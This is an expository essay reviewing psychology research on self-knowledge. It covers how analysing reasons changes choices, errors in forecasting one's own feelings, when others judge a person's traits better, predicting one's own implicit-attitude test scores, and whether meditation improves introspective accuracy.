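In the poster experiment, the 14 women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster had an average satisfaction of −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women in the comparison group who chose one. This fits the account poorly, because if giving reasons harms people by leading them to the wrong poster, the two groups should have been equally happy. Some of the women who gave reasons may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, or the difference may be due to chance in such small groups. Listing faults might also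 have made them more critical of whichever poster they took home. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that giving reasons changes choices than to the idea that people's original taste returns, which Wilson's group accept needs a more direct test.

### Jam, courses and couples

The poster experiment followed two studies that used expert opinion as the criterion instead. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. In the second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that matched expert opinion less closely, and so did another group who rated every feature of every course.

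Wilson's group later acknowledged that someone who prefers a jam experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. She has misjudged her tastes only if she ends up liking her choice less than she expected. In the poster study, the researchers therefore measured how satisfied the women later were with their posters, which is a better test than agreement with experts.

People's reports of how they feel about a relationship can be checked against a more public fact, whether the couple stays together. In 1984, Wilson, Dana Dunn and colleagues asked people to rate their dating relationships, after having some of them analyse why the relationship was going as it was. Months later, the researchers checked which couples were still together. The ratings predicted this fairly well for people who had not analysed their reasons, but much less well for those who had.

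The reasons people gave may still have been true. A woman who feels close to her boyfriend may find it easier to say that he lives an hour away than to explain why she feels close to him. If she then rates the relationship lower, the distance could be a real drawback but have little to do with whether she leaves him. Her rating is less informative because she has given too much weight to something true.

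Wilson's group ran all these experiments, so their consistent results are weaker evidence than independent replications would be. Murray Millar and Abraham Tesser provided some independent support in a 1986 study where people rated puzzles after focusing either on their reasons or on their feelings. Ratings made after focusing on feelings better predicted which puzzles people played with for fun, while ratings made after focusing on reasons better predicted which ones they used to prepare for a test. This suggests that analysing reasons is harmful mainly when people will later act on their feelings.

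Knowing a subject well may also protect people from the effects of giving reasons. In the poster study, women who had taken few art courses were much less satisfied if they had given reasons (−0.54) than if they had not (0.21). Among women who had taken more courses, the gap was small (−0.02 and 0.14). With so few participants, the difference between these gaps could be due to chance, but an earlier study of political opinions found a similar pattern. Wilson's group suggest that people who know a subject well have beliefs that mostly support the same judgment, so whichever reasons come to mind will agree with how they already feel.

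People also have fewer misleading reasons to give for liking some things. Wilson's group give the example of a can opener, which people probably like for reasons close to the plausible ones. The same may have been true of the tables of homes in the studies by Morris and colleagues, since participants had little to respond to except the listed features, and many reported their priorities accurately.

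Repeating the analysis doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Wilson and a colleague asked people to analyse their reasons on four occasions, their attitudes changed about as much as after one. But attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes in this way, and may strengthen the feeling. Analysis could be useful when someone wants to change a reaction, such as a fear of public speaking.

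### Predicting how long a feeling will last

A person who chooses a poster to take home expects to go on liking it. Psychologists call such predictions about one's own feelings affective forecasts. The best-known finding about them is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. The woman who turned down the job made such a forecast if she expected to stay glad for months.

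Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune neglect*, found that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after six kinds of event, including the end of a relationship, an election defeat and rejection by an employer. In one study, assistant professors awaiting a decision on tenure, a permanent university post, predicted how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied it. The researchers compared these predictions with the reported happiness of former assistant professors whose cases had already been decided. Those still waiting expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for the first five years, but former assistant professors who had been denied tenure were not significantly less happy than those who had received it.

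The forecasts and the later reports came from different people, so the study can't show that any one professor was wrong. Former colleagues who had coped well may also have been more willing to answer. The election study avoided the first problem by surveying the same voters before the result and a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate were happier than they had predicted.

Gilbert's group proposed that people overlook their own ability to recover. They used the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad news easier to live with, such as finding fault with whoever delivered it. To test this, they had students apply for a job. Some faced one interviewer who asked irrelevant questions, while others faced a panel that asked relevant ones and could reject them only if its members agreed. Students expected rejection to feel about equally bad in both cases, but ten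 minutes after being turned down, those who had faced the single interviewer felt better. They had an easy excuse and had not foreseen that they would use it.

The students failed to understand a mental process, as did the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. They could have been right about how rejection feels at first and still have misjudged how quickly they would explain it away.

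Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a second cause, focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event and underestimate the effect of everything else. For example, a football fan imagines his team winning and forgets that he will have deadlines at work that week. Focalism can therefore exaggerate forecasts of both pleasure and pain, whereas the psychological immune system explains only why bad feelings fade sooner than people expect.

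Imagining an event can mislead people in other ways. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people estimating the happiness of someone with incurable blindness tend to imagine how they themselves would feel, rather than how that person feels. They also picture *becoming* blind rather than *being* blind, so they judge years of someone's life mainly by the shock of the first weeks. The institute notes that people often, but not always, overestimate how strongly an event will affect feelings. One exception is "future anhedonia", in which people expect an event to produce weaker feelings in the distant future than it would now.

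### Whether the question creates the error

In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that part of the impact bias came from how researchers worded their questions. For example, a researcher might ask a voter how happy she will be in general a month after her candidate loses. She may think the question is about her feelings towards the result and answer 3 out of 9. When the researcher later asks how happy she is, without mentioning the election, she thinks of her whole life and answers 6. The researcher records an error of three points, but if the voter would still have answered 3 to a question about the election, she correctly predicted her feelings about it.

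Levine's group tested this with an election and an exam grade. People accurately predicted how intensely they would feel *about* the event. But they overestimated its effect when the researchers asked them to predict their feelings in general and later measured those feelings without mentioning the event. Many participants also misunderstood the forecasting question in the way the objection assumes.

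Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine's group had overlooked relevant studies, and that people also overestimate their feelings when both questions are about the event. Asking about the event both times has a further problem, because the second question makes people think about it. If forecasters go wrong by expecting to think about an event more often than they will, this reminder may hide the mistake.

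The objection applies to the tenure study, because the former assistant professors rated their general happiness. The result is therefore weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge, since some forecasters may have known well how they would feel whenever they thought about losing their jobs. But for someone deciding how hard to work for tenure, general happiness is probably the more useful thing to predict. If she assumes that disappointment will affect her mood every day, she will give tenure too much importance, even if she is right about the disappointment itself.

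### Roommates and parents as forecasters

In *Self-knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn suggest trying to see oneself as others do. This helps only if the others are right. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) tested this by asking students, their roommates and their parents to assess the students' relationships and predict how long they would last.

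The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997) describes an early presentation of this research, with 74 students. The students, their roommates and their parents each rated how serious, satisfied and in love the couple were, and listed the relationship's strengths and challenges. The researchers checked on the couples after six months and again after a year. Roommates made the most accurate predictions, followed by parents and then the students themselves. The students were nevertheless more confident than the observers. They were also the most optimistic and concentrated on the relationship's strengths.

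Yet MacDonald and Ross found that the students' ratings of their relationships predicted which couples would still be together after a year better than their parents' or roommates' ratings did. An invented example shows how both results can be true. If six of ten couples last and every student predicts success, only six students are right. But if the six students whose relationships last also give the six highest ratings, a researcher could use those ratings to identify all ten outcomes correctly. The students would have had the information they needed but failed to use it in their forecasts.

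Roommates may also have predicted well without knowing much about the couple. Anyone who expects most student romances to end will often be right, and will predict better than an optimist if enough of them do end. Research on how long people take to finish tasks makes this more plausible. People usually underestimate how long they will take, but observers are no more accurate, because they overestimate it. An observer's different bias therefore improves predictions only when the outcome is closer to what the observer expects.

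A student who wants a better forecast might therefore start with how often relationships like hers last and then adjust for how satisfied she is, rather than simply adopt her roommate's opinion. This would combine an outsider's caution with her own reports of her feelings, which seem more informative than anyone else's.

### Which traits other people see better

The psychologist Simine Vazire has compared self-reports with other people's judgements across a wider range of traits. She predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard for others to see, such as anxiety. She expects others to be more accurate about highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge these calmly in themselves.

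Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, tested these predictions with 165 participants. Each rated their own personality, and four friends and up to four strangers rated it too. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the independent measures came from an IQ test, a group discussion with no appointed leader, and a two-minute speech about what participants liked and disliked about their bodies, given in front of a camera and deliberately stern experimenters.

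| Trait | Main evidence of the trait | Who judged it best |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Nervous hand and mouth movements during the speech | The person |
| Talkativeness and assertiveness | Behaviour in laboratory tasks | The person, friends and strangers did about equally well |
| Intelligence | IQ test | Friends |
| Creativity | Performance in the laboratory | Friends |

People also judged their own self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. The anxiety result is striking because the measure was behaviour that anyone watching the film could see. People who described themselves as anxious fidgeted more, although their friends often hadn't recognised the trait. However, participants may have filled in the form by remembering earlier speeches, which wouldn't require introspection.

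The visibility of talkativeness can explain why friends judged it as accurately as the participants themselves did. A person who means to be friendly can overlook her own unfriendly manner because she knows her intentions, while others see only her behaviour. But in her essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire predicts that others will judge overt behaviour better than the person herself, and in this study they only matched her. The strangers also had an advantage because they had met the participant in the laboratory, where the researchers measured some of the same behaviour.

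Self-regard can distort people's views of themselves in either direction. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that some people overrated their own desirable traits and others underrated them, so their ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Friends and family were often more flattering than the people themselves, but they still ranked people in roughly the right order, giving the cleverest the highest ratings. Friends' ratings may therefore be more useful than self-ratings for judging which of two colleagues is cleverer, though neither can be used to work out a person's IQ.

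The number of friends also matters, because one friend's mistakes can cancel out another's. Suppose each friend's rating correlates with the criterion at 0.3, and friends' ratings correlate with one another at 0.3. The average of four such ratings correlates with the criterion at

0.3 × √(4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)) = 0.44

The combined ratings of four friends could therefore be more accurate than a person's self-rating that correlated at 0.35, even though she knew herself better than any one of them did. A fair comparison needs to separate what each friend knows from the benefit of asking several friends.

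*Love isn't blind* (Manis, 2022) reports that romantic partners judged each other's abilities about as accurately as people judged their own, which gives some reason for caution about the friends' advantage. Vazire's account would suggest that partners should do better, since abilities are desirable. Partners may have too much at stake themselves, because having a clever partner is flattering.

Laboratory tasks also capture only a few hours of a person's life. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared ratings by participants and people close to them with the participants' everyday behaviour, sampled by a recorder that they carried for four days and that switched on at regular intervals. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants were better judges of how much they argued, while people close to them were better judges of how often they went to class. Visibility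 does not obviously explain either difference, since friends can see both activities. Wishful thinking could explain participants' mistakes about attending class, but it might also be expected to make them misjudge how much they argue.

### Using someone else's experience

Roommates and friends can be useful because they know the person. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues tested whether a stranger could also help. Twenty-five women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The women who had the stranger's report predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Participants nevertheless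 believed that information about the event itself would be a better guide.

The first woman's advantage was that she had already met the man, so her reaction reflected things that a profile can't convey, such as whether he listened. She had no special insight into the second woman, so her report is a good guide only to the extent that people react alike. If differences between the men explain 40% of the variation in women's enjoyment, and the rest is personal taste or chance, two women's ratings of the same men should correlate at about 0.4. A woman's own forecasts would be a better guide only if they correlated with her later enjoyment at more than 0.4.

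Another weakness of the experiment is that a woman who learns that her predecessor had a good time may relax and enjoy the date more, which would make the report a more accurate prediction. The experiment also measured her enjoyment by what she said afterwards, so it can't show that either woman reported her feelings correctly.

Someone else's experience is most useful for choices that a person can't try out. The woman who turned down the job will never know how she would have felt after six months of commuting, but she can ask the man who accepted it. If he is miserable in traffic, she has some reason to think she would have been too. If he says he likes the drive because he listens to audiobooks, she has to rely again on her own forecast of whether she would have enjoyed it the same way.

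## Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on tests of their implicit attitudes. These predictions could be checked in the same session, while most forecasts of feelings take weeks or months to check. An implicit attitude is an evaluation that researchers infer from the speed of a person's responses rather than from a direct question, whereas they infer implicit motives from stories. Many psychologists used to assume that implicit attitudes were unconscious, partly because they correlate weakly with the opinions people state. If they were unconscious, people should have no special ability to predict their scores.

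### How the test works

The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. In a version about race, a person sorts faces and words as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys:

1. In the first combined task, White faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words.
2. She then practises sorting the faces alone, with their keys swapped.
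3. In the second combined task, Black faces share a key with pleasant words, and White faces share a key with unpleasant words.

Suppose she takes 720 milliseconds per item in the first combined task and 800 in the second. Her score, called D, is the difference divided by the standard deviation of her reaction times, a measure of how much they vary. If the standard deviation is 200 milliseconds, D is (800 − 720) / 200, or 0.40. Researchers would take this as a more positive spontaneous reaction to White people. By convention, they treat scores between −0.15 and 0.15 as showing little or no preference.

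Hahn's participants, American students, predicted their scores on five tests before taking them. Three tests compared Asian, Black and Latino people with White people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. The experimenters told the students to attend to their spontaneous reactions to photographs of each pair of groups, then predict which group they would favour on each test and by how much.

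The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's five predictions and five scores. The correlations averaged 0.54, with a median of 0.67. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 replications and found a somewhat lower average of 0.44. People tested online were less accurate. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17, so they are not fully independent of the original research.

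### Accurate patterns and inaccurate labels

These correlations show whether a person knows which of her preferences are stronger. Most research on implicit attitudes instead uses correlations across people, as the studies of school choices did. An invented example shows how each person's correlation can be perfect while the correlation across people is zero. Predictions are on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no preference.

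| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Score 0.2, prediction 5 | Score 0, prediction 4 | Score −0.2, prediction 3 |
| Ben | Score 0.4, prediction 6 | Score 0, prediction 4 | Score −0.4, prediction 2 |
| Carla | Score 0.6, prediction 5 | Score 0, prediction 4 | Score −0.6, prediction 3 |

Each person's predictions rise and fall exactly with their scores, so the correlation within each person is 1. But on the first test, Carla has the highest score and makes the same prediction as Anna, who has the lowest, and the correlation across the three people is zero. To do better, Carla would have to know how other people use the scale and be willing to say that she is "a lot more positive" towards one group.

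Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, tested whether embarrassment about prejudice makes people choose mild labels. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict their scores on tests that compared bread with croissants, cake and other baked goods. They then compared the results with those of 359 people who had predicted their attitudes to social groups in the same laboratory. The last row of the table shows how well people's scores matched the predictions of another randomly chosen participant.

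| Average correlation | Social groups | Baked goods |
|---|---|---|
| Within each person | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Across people, for each test | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Within each person, using someone else's predictions | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Preferences were equally strong for baked goods and social groups, with an average size of 0.42. But people used the whole scale for baked goods, while for social groups they rarely chose anything stronger than "slightly more positive", even when their scores were high. This helps explain why the correlation across people was higher for baked goods.

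Even for baked goods, people correctly predicted whether they would show a preference in only 53% of the tests, by the usual scoring convention. For social groups, the figure was 50%. Goedderz (2023) points out that people are often surprised by their scores, although they can predict the pattern. The two findings are compatible, since someone can know that she reacts less warmly to one group than to another and still be shocked when a researcher calls her preference strong.

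### What people acknowledge afterwards

Making the predictions also seems to change what people say about themselves. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski report six studies in which people predicted their responses to pictures of minority groups. In three studies, those who made predictions later expressed more bias when asked directly, and their stated preferences agreed more closely with their IAT scores. In the other three, they were more willing to acknowledge being racially biased.

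Attending to their reactions may have shown participants something they had overlooked, or they may have known about these reactions all along and felt freer to mention them. In Hahn's prediction studies, the experimenters explain that spontaneous reactions can differ from a person's considered attitudes, which makes a biased reaction less damning to admit. Participants may also infer from the instructions that the experimenter expects some bias. That could explain why they report more of it. It less easily explains why their stated preferences agree more closely with their scores, because the correlation would not change if everyone's reported bias rose by the same amount.

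### Sensing an attitude or working it out

Someone could predict her own scores well without sensing any reaction. She might know that people in her society tend to favour White people over minorities, and children over adults, and assume that she is typical. The last row of the table shows that, for social groups, a stranger's predictions were nearly as accurate as participants' own.

The stranger's predictions were not quite as accurate as people's own for social groups, and only about half as accurate for baked goods, on which tastes differ more. When Goedderz and Hahn used both sets of predictions together, people's own predictions contributed about as much for baked goods (0.39) as for social groups (0.43), while the stranger's contributed 0.06 for baked goods and 0.22 for social groups. This is good evidence that people know something about their own reactions beyond what is common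 in their culture.

The comparison with strangers doesn't show that people sense their own reactions. The strangers had been predicting their own scores, and the researchers compared those predictions with the scores of someone the strangers knew nothing about. A friend who knew that this person bought a croissant every morning would probably have done better. A proper observer control would use such a friend.

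Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, investigated how people make their predictions by asking 86 people to predict how strongly they would associate men and women with pairs of qualities, such as mathematics and language or career and family. A warm feeling towards women would be little help in predicting whether one links women with language. If people relied only on such feelings, they should predict stereotypes less accurately than likes and dislikes. But their predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with their measured associations, so they must have used other information. They may have noticed how easily a female mathematician came to mind.

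Predicting one's own implicit attitudes may be partly introspection and partly self-inference. The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that participants predict their scores before taking the test, when they have not yet observed their responses. But participants can remember earlier behaviour. A woman who has noticed that she is tense around a certain group can use that to predict a slow response on the test.

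To remove this kind of background knowledge, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (*Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, 2024) created new attitudes in the laboratory. In four studies with 4,448 people, they pushed participants' implicit attitudes in one direction and their stated attitudes in the other. People who could sense their implicit attitudes should have predicted them correctly even when these conflicted with their stated attitudes. But predictions were either unrelated to implicit attitudes or accurate only for people whose implicit and stated attitudes still agreed.

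*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 people. On average, predictions shifted in the same direction as people's stated attitudes and away from their implicit ones. The standardised coefficient relating predictions to implicit attitudes, where 0 means no relationship, was 0.35 among people whose stated and implicit attitudes agreed and 0.06 among those whose attitudes conflicted. The pattern held for two ways of creating the attitudes and two ways of measuring them.

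These experiments seriously weaken the case for inner access. Implicit attitudes to familiar groups usually point in roughly the same direction as a person's opinions and cultural knowledge, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of these the person used. When the researchers separated implicit attitudes from opinions, people's predictions mostly followed their opinions. These results are evidence that people are sometimes unaware of the mental contents behind their implicit biases. Gawronski (2019) had claimed that there was no such evidence.

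But an attitude formed a few minutes ago may produce a much fainter reaction than one held since childhood. The eight experiments also changed implicit attitudes less than stated ones (0.22 compared with 0.59), so participants had less to notice.

Stated opinions can't explain everything in the earlier studies either. In the German data on social groups, people's stated feelings correlated with their scores at 0.36, compared with 0.52 for their predictions. When Goedderz and Hahn used both together, the contribution of stated feelings fell to 0.09. Predictions may have done better partly because the prediction question showed people the same photographs and made the same comparison as the test. Still, people based their predictions on something more than the opinions they had just given, perhaps a reaction they felt or a memory of how they usually behave.

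### What an IAT score measures

IAT scores are noisy, which limits how accurately anyone can predict them. In the Cologne study, the reliability of the tests ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. With a reliability of 0.7, even someone who knew her attitudes perfectly would reach an average correlation of only about √0.7, or 0.84, between her predictions and her scores. Each person's correlation is also noisy because it is calculated from only five pairs of numbers.

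It is also unclear how far the scores reflect the person's own attitudes. In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, Karpinski and Hilton (2001) found that exposing people to new associations changed their scores but not their stated attitudes. If a score partly reflects the associations a person has encountered, she can predict it well by knowing what her culture associates with a group. If a stranger also predicts her score accurately, that might be because the test measures associations they share, and it would not show that her own prediction was a guess.

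According to *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*, people can control or fake their responses, and some research suggests that race IATs and questionnaires measure the same attitude. If both measure the same attitude, it's less surprising that people can predict their IAT scores, and their predictions are weak evidence that they have access to hidden attitudes.

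Finally, predicting one's IAT score is not the same as predicting how one will treat other people. The original claim that people are unaware of their biases was interesting largely because those biases were supposed to affect how they act. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) combined 217 research reports and found a small relationship between IAT scores and behaviour towards other groups, which varied greatly between studies. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about its size.

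### Internal inattentional blindness

Adam Morris, who worked on the experiments with newly created attitudes and led the studies of choices between homes and films, has proposed that inattention might keep people from noticing a mental process that they could notice. He draws on an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which people busy with another task failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, even though the gorilla was easy to see. By contrast, a word that flashes up for a hundredth of a second may be too weak to reach awareness however closely someone watches.

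Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that some mental processes are like the gorilla and others like the word. He calls the first possibility internal inattentional blindness, the hypothesis that some mental processes go unnoticed only because attention was elsewhere. He has in mind events at a fairly general level of description, not every step the brain takes:

| Activity | What attention might reveal | What it probably couldn't reveal |
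|---|---|---|
| Judging how common murder is | Examples came to mind easily, so it seemed common | How memory found the examples |
| Comparing two shapes at different angles | Turning one of them in the mind | The calculations that turned it |
| Seeing how far away something is | Nothing about the process | How the brain works out distance |

In the first row, a woman who noticed that she was relying on how easily examples came to mind would know about as much as the psychologists who first described this habit. Reading about the habit in a book would not count, because she would have a theory about her mind rather than an observation of it. Morris admits that the boundary between the second and third columns is vague.

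He also leaves open what happens when people miss a process. They may not be conscious of it, or they may be dimly conscious of it but forget it at once or fail to interpret it. Leaving this open makes his hypothesis easier to defend, but it becomes harder to tell whether training reveals hidden processes or just helps people remember ones they were already dimly conscious of.

Much of the support for the idea that people can learn to notice overlooked thoughts comes from therapists and meditation teachers. Aaron Beck, who developed cognitive therapy, wrote that his patients barely noticed some of the thoughts affecting their moods until he directed their attention to them. Many people who meditate report similar discoveries. These reports may be accurate, but a patient who expects to find gloomy thoughts might infer that she had them rather than notice them. Some clinical researchers think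 therapy gives people useful stories about their minds that need not be true. Morris agrees that such reports, even in large numbers, are not good evidence.

Morris considers Hahn's research the experimental work that comes closest to supporting his hypothesis, because people could report their implicit attitudes after attending to them and seemed not to have fully acknowledged them before. But his own experiments with Kurdi and Melnikoff suggest that people infer these attitudes. Studies of meditation, guided interviews and feedback on confidence also provide indirect evidence, since more accurate reports could come from better memory or better guesses.

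Morris expects mental processes to be much harder to notice than the gorilla, which people see as soon as someone tells them to look for it. Mental processes can last a tenth of a second or less, and are probably fainter than things people see and hear. A person also has to attend to them while doing the task that produces them, and may not like what she finds. Morris thinks most people would need training to notice them.

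These obstacles are plausible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. If people still can't report a process after a month of training, defenders of the hypothesis can say that those people needed a year. Titchener could reply similarly when observers found no image in their thoughts. Morris also claims only that *some* unnoticed processes could become conscious, so a failure with one of them would not prove him wrong.

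Wilson is more pessimistic. In *Strangers to Ourselves*, he wrote that people have no direct access to the adaptive unconscious "no matter how hard we try". He argued that the mind evolved to work largely outside consciousness, so direct access may be impossible. Morris replies that researchers have nearly always tested people with no training in introspection. He compares this to deciding that nobody can understand calculus because eight-year-olds can't. But some adults can show that they understand calculus by solving problems that others can check, and nobody has yet shown that trained introspection succeeds in a comparable way.

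### A test that could show improvement

Morris sets out three steps for finding out whether attention makes a hidden process conscious:

1. Get people to attend to the process, either by pointing it out or by training them to attend to their thoughts in general.
2. Compare their reports with an objective measure of the process, and see whether they become more accurate.
3. Show that the improvement did not come from better inference.

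One of his examples is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like an unfamiliar thing more after encountering it repeatedly. They typically deny that familiarity influenced them and attribute their liking to some irrelevant feature instead.

A study might test whether a course in attending to one's thoughts helps people report more accurately how much familiarity influences their liking. Half the participants would take the course. Everyone would then see a series of unfamiliar shapes, some of them many times, rate how much they liked each one, and say how much familiarity had influenced the rating. The experimenters would compare both groups' reports with an objective measure of that influence, the average difference in liking between repeated and new shapes.

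The course would not mention familiarity, because anyone who had heard of the mere-exposure effect could give the right answer without noticing anything. But a participant might still guess that people like familiar things. To detect this, Morris suggests using a fact that few people would guess, which is that the effect disappears when all the repetitions of a shape come one after another.

| | Repetitions spread out | Repetitions in a row |
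|---|---|---|
| Does repetition increase liking? | Yes | No |
| Report from someone who notices the influence | "Familiarity affected me" | "Familiarity did not affect me" |
| Report from someone who guesses that people like familiar things | "Familiarity affected me" | "Familiarity affected me" |

She could also work out the right answer by looking back at her own ratings. Morris therefore recommends giving an observer the same training and as much information about her as possible, such as a video of her doing the task. If the training improved her reports about herself more than it improved the observer's judgements of her, better reasoning from outward evidence would be unlikely to explain the difference. She might still have learned to infer the influence from feelings that the observer can't see, and Morris accepts that this would be difficult to rule out.

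The training might also change the effect. A participant who notices that a shape feels familiar could decide not to let this sway her, and then she would be right to deny any influence. The experimenters would therefore need to measure the effect again in the trained group instead of assuming it was as strong as in everyone else. Even so, like Nisbett and Wilson, they would usually know only the average effect for a group.

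If trained participants gave different answers for the two kinds of repetition and observers could not, Wilson would have to explain how the participants did it. If training made no difference, Morris could say it was too short or of the wrong kind. That result would count against him only if researchers had agreed beforehand on how much practice should be enough.

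## Whether practice improves accuracy

Therapists and meditation teachers often assume that people can learn to observe their own minds more accurately. Morris regards this assumption as fundamental to their methods and largely untested. The assumption is hard to test for motives because researchers would have to find out what motivated each person before and after the training. It is easier to test for bodily sensations and confidence, because researchers can compare reports of sensations with physiological measurements, and a person's confidence in an answer with whether the answer was right.

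### Meditators and the sense of touch

In a Buddhist practice called the body scan, a meditator moves her attention slowly over her body and notes what she feels at each point. Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, studied 38 meditators with 1 to 15,000 hours of experience. After a body scan of about 30 minutes, the meditators rated from 1 to 9 how clear or intense their sensations had been in 20 parts of the body. They had to use the whole scale, so someone who felt more everywhere couldn't give high ratings throughout.

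Fox and colleagues took their criterion from two earlier studies. In one, 48 people tried to tell whether one or two points were touching their skin, which they could do with the points much closer together on a fingertip than on the calf. The other used neurosurgery on 126 patients to show how much of the brain's touch area responds to each part of the body. The researchers ranked the 20 parts on each measure and combined the rankings.

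| Part of the body | Combined sensitivity rank (20 is most sensitive) | Average rating by the least experienced | Average rating by the most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | 20 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Lips | 19 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Middle finger | 18 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Chest | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Back | 2 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Thigh | 1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The ratings in the table come from the nine people with the least practice, who averaged 28 hours, and the nine with the most, who averaged 7,231. The correlation between each person's 20 ratings and the combined ranks averaged 0.44 in the experienced group and −0.11 among the novices. Averaging the experienced group's ratings first raises the correlation to 0.87, largely because individual errors cancel out, so that figure doesn't describe a typical meditator. Across all 38 people, accuracy correlated at 0.45 with the logarithm of total hours, a scale on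 which going from 10 to 20 hours counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The researchers did not measure the meditators' own skin sensitivity or brain areas. If a meditator had an unusually sensitive back and correctly reported clear sensations there, they would have scored her as less accurate. The two published measures also rank some body parts differently. The palm is ninth on the skin test but 18th by brain area.

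A more basic problem is that the researchers asked what people had felt during the session but judged the answers against how sensitive each part of the body usually is. A beginner who has sat still for half an hour may feel her back more than her fingertips because it aches, so the novices may have been right to give their backs the highest rating.

The experienced meditators may have known what they were supposed to feel. Teachers of the practice say that sensations vary in intensity across the body, and Fox and colleagues describe the fingertips and face as typically clear and the back and legs as duller. Someone who has heard this many times could give ratings that fit the criterion without noticing much. An observer control would help test this. If people who had never meditated could guess the pattern equally well from what they knew about touch, the experienced group's ratings would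 be weak evidence of introspection.

Fox and colleagues considered another explanation, that long practice improves the sense of touch itself. This is plausible, since *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* cites a study in which tai chi practitioners had a finer sense of touch than non-practitioners. But Fox and colleagues think it unlikely, partly because nobody touched the participants during the session and partly because participants had to compare their sensations from memory. A general improvement in touch would also leave the order of the body parts unchanged.

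### Why more hours need not mean more skill

The study was cross-sectional, comparing different people at one time, so those who kept practising may have been unusual from the start. The same may be true of the meditators who noticed more swapped photographs.

Suppose 100 people take up meditation. Half already sense their bodies clearly, half don't, and practice doesn't change this for anyone. Meditation is more rewarding for people who feel something when they do it, so every five years 40% of those still meditating in the first group quit, compared with 80% in the second.

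| | At the start | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sensers still meditating | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Others still meditating | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Share who sense clearly | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A researcher who tested all these people would find that accuracy rose with experience, quickly at first and then more slowly. Fox and colleagues found a curve of this general shape and note that it resembles the learning curve for many skills. But people dropping out can produce the same curve without any learning.

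Time spent on other kinds of meditation also predicted accuracy, even after the researchers allowed for hours of body scanning. They suggest that introspective skill may carry over from one practice to another. But people with a talent for introspection would probably spend more time on every kind of meditation, so this result doesn't separate training from selection either. Age is a less likely explanation, because it did not predict accuracy, even though the experienced group was on average about 20 years older than the novices.

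Fox and colleagues acknowledge that people who keep meditating may have had better introspection to begin with. To test this, researchers could randomly assign beginners to learn the body scan immediately or later, and test everyone before and after the first group's training. Measuring each participant's own sensitivity to touch would also address the weakness in the criterion.

### Feeling a heartbeat

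According to *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity*, people generally score higher on questionnaires about body awareness after a mindfulness course. But experienced meditators have mostly done no better than other people on tests of whether they can feel their hearts beating.

*Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence* describes one of the more careful comparisons, by Khalsa and colleagues. They tested non-meditators and Tibetan Buddhist and Kundalini meditators with more than 15 years' practice. Each person was tested on two occasions. In one task, participants took the pulse in their wrist and judged whether a series of tones coincided with the beats. The meditators were no more accurate than the non-meditators at this or at a similar test of heartbeat detection.

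Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Preliminary evidence about the effects of meditation on interoceptive sensitivity*, neither long-term meditators nor people who had completed a mindfulness course detected their heartbeats better than non-meditators, although both groups were less anxious and depressed. *Psychophysiology of duration estimation in experienced mindfulness meditators and matched controls* compares 22 experienced meditators with 22 controls matched for age, sex and education, and reports no difference in heartbeat perception.

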